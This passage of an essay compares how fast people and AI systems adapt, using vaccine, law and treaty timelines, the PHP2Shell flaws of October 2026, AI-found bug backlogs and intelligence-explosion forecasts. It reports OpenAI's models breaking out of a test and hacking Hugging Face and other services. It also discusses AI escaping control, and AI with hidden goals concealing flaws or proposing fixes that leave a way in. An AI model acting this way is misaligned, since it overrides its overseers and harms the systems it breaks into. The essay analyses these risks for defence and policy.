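| Developing a vaccine (COVID-19) | Publication of the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020 to first dose outside a trial on 8 December | 332 days | Clinical trials | Public record |
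| Passing a law (EU AI Act) | Proposal on 21 April 2021 to enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 | 5 years and 3 months | Negotiation, then a phased start | Public record |
| Agreeing a treaty (autonomous weapons) | Start of UN talks to agreement to begin drafting in November 2026 | 13 years, with no treaty yet | Disagreement between governments | The Science Diplomat |

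None of these is a full response time. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. OpenAI's staff took about two days to notice GPT-4o's flattery, so a faster halt would hardly have shortened that response. OpenAI's monitoring can stop a training job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. This avoids waiting for a person, but only for dangers that somebody anticipated. A halt order also works only on computers that OpenAI controls.

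Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the release of the virus's genetic sequence, but Americans outside its trials could not get it until late December 2020. A designer who thought a thousand times faster would have saved two days at most. Producing and distributing COVID-19 vaccines took longer still, and half of the world's population had not received a dose until about November 2021.

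The EU AI Act is an example of cultural lag. The European Commission proposed it before ChatGPT existed, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models until lawmakers added them during the negotiations. At OpenAI's recent pace of one new model every four months, a developer could train about 16 models between the proposal and the start of the powers to enforce those rules. The weapons talks will take longer, because experts now have two years to write a text and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

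Some of these human responses are faster than those of AI systems. Training a new model, for example, can take longer than PHP's developers needed for their fix. The ratio of response times therefore depends on which human response is compared with which AI response. If an agent changes tactics every hour and only a new law can stop it, the law takes more than 40,000 times as long as each change of tactics, but if a halt order can stop it, people respond about a hundred times faster than the agent.

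### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Software security is the best-measured contest of this kind, because companies often record when someone found a flaw, when a fix came out and when attacks began. However, the people on both sides mostly use AI, so these records don't directly compare humans with AI.

PHP's developers saw the first signs of one of the two flaws in 2024, while they were fixing another problem. They worked out several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. The security team decided by consensus and struggled to choose. Nobody knew how an attacker could exploit the flaw, so the work stalled and restarted over months. The PHP Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

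On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP with the help of AI. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported that an attacker could use the flaw to take control of a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Fixing it became the security staff's top priority, and people eventually worked on it around the clock. From the start of the audit to the public fix, the cycle took

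12 + 71 = 83 days.

If AI had found the flaw in one day, the total would still have been 72.

News of the two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, leaked shortly before the planned release, and the PHP Foundation published the fixes a day early. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Amazon had already detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*). Attempts became widespread soon after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

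Few of these attempts seem to have worked. By 26 October some attacks had succeeded, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security company GreyNoise runs deliberately vulnerable servers to see what attackers do. Its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 attempts in the week after the release and only two successes, both on 28 October. But the same day, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls.

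The defenders had a head start because the largest web hosts secretly received the fixes before the public did. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, thinks this secrecy probably prevented many break-ins, but adds that the flaws were hard to exploit and that defenders "got lucky". In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of successful attacks can't settle this, because there would have been few whether the precautions worked or the danger was never very great.

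The fixes cover only PHP 8.2 and later, and Greig cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a fix. The owners of those systems would not reach the last step of the adaptation cycle, putting the response to use. Someone publicly disclosed another dangerous PHP flaw two days after the October release, and PHP's developers were still preparing the fix nearly four weeks later, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*.

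### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

AI has sped up finding software flaws more than fixing them. Anthropic publishes a list of flaws from Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use its models to secure software. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws on the list marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4%. The final share should be higher, because some of the reports were presumably recent and even an urgent fix can take 71 days.

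Finding software flaws faster can leave maintainers with a longer queue. Suppose researchers report 100 real flaws a month and maintainers can fix 40. After a year, 720 flaws are waiting. If AI helps researchers find ten times as many flaws but doesn't speed up fixing, the queue grows to 11,520. An attacker who independently finds one of those flaws could exploit it. But a fixed flaw usually stays fixed, so defenders could eventually gain more than attackers if AI found most of the flaws in a program and maintainers could keep up.

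False alarms add to the work. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team disclosed 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team check and group the reports, but "a person makes every call and works on every patch".

Attackers were getting faster even before the current AI models. The security company Mandiant found that the average time from the release of a fix to the first known exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to install half of the fixes for flaws that attackers were known to be using. If attackers need five days and defenders need 55, attackers are ahead about 92% of the time in the turn-taking model.

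That overstates the danger. An attacker who is ahead of defenders on one flaw still has to reach a vulnerable machine and get past any other protection, and most organisations don't face a capable attacker every day. Organisations also differ widely from the averages. A large web host can update its servers in hours, while a small business may not know that it uses PHP.

### A century of progress in a decade

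AI might put people under similar pressure in many fields at once. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after AI systems match human researchers. They worry that human decisions and institutions would not speed up nearly as much.

If the events of 1925–2025 were squeezed into a single decade, the United States would drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the project to build it. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. This would matter only if people didn't speed up too. In that case, it would be as though they had lived through the real century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

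Rules can slow people down even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the Food and Drug Administration has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

Their forecast rests on a standard economic model of research:

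rate of progress = α · S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

S is the total research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. Doubling the effort less than doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Progress also gets harder as technology advances, because people find the easiest ideas first. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort must first rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year, instead of the usual 4%, to offset the growing difficulty. Over ten years, that comes to

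21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620 times the original effort.

AI systems might increase their research effort far more than human researchers could. In the more cautious of two scenarios, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort. Over a decade it grows about ten-million-fold, which in this model gives more than 300 years' worth of progress.

### Experiments and factories

Research also needs laboratories, materials and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by assuming that thinking makes up 70% of the input to research and physical work and equipment the other 30%. If the physical part did not grow at all, thinking would have to increase by about

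80 × 1.57¹⁰ ≈ 7,400 times.

They round this up to 10,000, which is still far below ten million.

However, the calculation assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments. Suppose a project takes ten years, six of them spent on trials that nobody can shorten. Even infinitely fast thinking would only cut it to six years, less than doubling the speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a model in which extra researchers become much less useful because they have to wait for experiments. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about 13 times faster, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that in this model "the case no longer seems clear".

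They give several reasons to expect rapid progress anyway. AI researchers could get more out of existing data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the remaining ones far better. Investors would also pay for more laboratories if each experiment became more valuable. A century's worth of progress doesn't require every field to speed up, since very fast progress in mathematics and computing could make up for slow progress in medicine.

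That last argument works for average progress, but not for response times. People threatened by a new virus need a vaccine, and a hundred years of progress in mathematics doesn't replace the clinical trial. Likewise, an AI that needed a new kind of chip or weapon would have to wait for tests and factories. The largest imbalance would come in contests such as hacking, where an attacker can do nearly everything on a computer while the defender has to persuade thousands of organisations to install a fix.

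Production could speed up later. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion" in which robots and automated factories build more of themselves. In one example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years at full capacity, and they use three-quarters of their capacity to do so. Their number then grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years, doubling about every two and a half years. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or roughly 25 years.

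A second calculation gives much faster growth. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and could work five times as many hours as a person. If it replaced labour costing $50,000 a year per worker, it would earn

5 × $50,000 − $25,000 = $225,000 a year

after running costs, and pay for itself in under six months. But this assumes a robot as capable as the workers it replaces, and a robot that pays for itself in six months is no use until someone has built a factory to make it. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months, which is exceptionally fast. People would also have to build the first sophisticated robots, so production should hold back AI systems as well as people for at least some years.

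### Whether slow adoption protects people

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on "human and organizational change". Even if AI finds new drugs much faster, for instance, clinical trials will still take years. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and want researchers to ask how to speed up trials without making them less safe.

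Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Factories also took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

This argument is strong for harms that depend on somebody adopting AI. A hospital that waits ten years to let an AI system prescribe drugs avoids the system's mistakes during that time. Waiting doesn't protect the hospital from an AI agent that breaks into its computers, because the agent doesn't need the hospital's permission.

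Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. The victims were vulnerable regardless of how quickly they had adopted AI. Once OpenAI knew about the problem, it acted quickly, pausing parts of its training for two weeks and announcing new safety rules.

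An organisation's slowness can help an AI that acts without permission. A company that puts off installing an AI agent out of caution may also put off installing security fixes, which leaves its servers easier for such an AI to break into.

Still, slow adoption offers some protection. An AI that escaped its developer's control would have fewer machines to take over if people had connected fewer power stations, factories and weapons to AI systems. People could also switch off AI more easily if they had not come to depend on it. Kapoor and colleagues want a range of defences besides slow adoption, and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

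### Preparing before a capability spreads

A dangerous capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and becomes cheaper later. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues argue that controlling what every model can do becomes harder as more developers can train such models, so society also has to reduce the harm that a given capability causes. They distinguish between avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. With AI-assisted hacking, for example, a government might punish attackers, help hospitals update their software, and fund backups for restoring lost records.

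They describe a cycle in which society assesses the risks, develops responses and puts them into practice. This closely resembles the adaptation cycle, except that people can start it before anyone has suffered harm, which genetic evolution can't do.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner argues that governments should use this time to prepare, because trying to keep a capability from most people permanently is unrealistic and would require too much control over them.

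The buffer between a capability's first appearance and its spread helps only if people can prepare before it ends. If a capability spreads 12 months after it first appears, people who need three months to notice it and six to prepare have three months to spare. If they need ten months to notice it, they won't be ready until four months after it spreads. Governments could improve their chances of being ready in time by having developers report new capabilities early or by preparing general defences in advance.

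The web hosts that received PHP's fixes before the public had a small buffer of this kind. So did the organisations in Project Glasswing, to which Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 while withholding it from the public because of the model's hacking ability. But the buffer depends on the developer noticing the capability and choosing to hold the model back. It also protects less against an AI that misbehaves inside the developer's own company, as OpenAI's models did, because the danger can arrive before the buffer has helped the rest of society.

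### Using AI to adapt faster

The clearest flaw in the gorilla comparison is that humans can use the abilities of AI systems. Some people protect gorillas with patrols, laws and veterinary care, but gorillas can't ask for this help or direct it. Humans can tell an AI system to look for a weakness in their defences and then act on what it finds. The PHP developers had known of a possible problem for about two years, and AI-assisted researchers showed within weeks how serious it was.

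If AI speeds up people and AI systems by the same factor, their relative adaptation speed stays the same. Suppose people take 100 days to answer a threat and an AI system takes ten to adapt in return. If AI help cuts both times in half, people still take ten times as long. The ratio falls only if the help shortens people's response time by a larger factor. People might have more room to speed up, since a person who reads 500 bug reports by hand has more time to save than a machine that already sorts them in minutes. But if most of the 100 days are spent on negotiations or trials, AI help with the reading will hardly change the total.

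MacAskill and Moorhouse think that advanced AI advisers could help a good deal with decisions, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the pace. They warn against leaving every problem to advanced AI, because some problems will arrive before it is ready to help. People may also find it easier to agree on how to share power before an intelligence explosion than after it has made some of them much more powerful.

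The main objection to relying on AI is that people may not be able to trust it. An AI system that pursued goals of its own could hide a flaw it had found or suggest a fix that left a way in. Even a system with good goals could fail at the worst moment. If a thousand AI guards were copies of one model, they might all miss the same attack.

People can guard against this by checking the work, but checking takes time. If an AI system writes a fix in an hour and a person needs two days to review it, a hundred fixes would need 200 days of reviewers' time. The organisation can hire more reviewers, wait, or install some fixes that nobody has checked. PHP's developers currently have a person work on every fix, so they depend less on the AI's honesty but can't work at its speed. If they let AI systems approve the fixes as well, they would respond faster, but the safety of most of the web would depend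 partly on what those systems approved.

Some work is much easier to check than to do. Writing a fix for a known attack may take days, but a computer can test within minutes whether it works. The test won't reveal new flaws that the fix introduced. Using AI tools from several companies, as the PHP project does with Anthropic and OpenAI, also helps if the tools don't have the same weaknesses. Neither method works as well for laws and treaties, because nobody can test a new law overnight.
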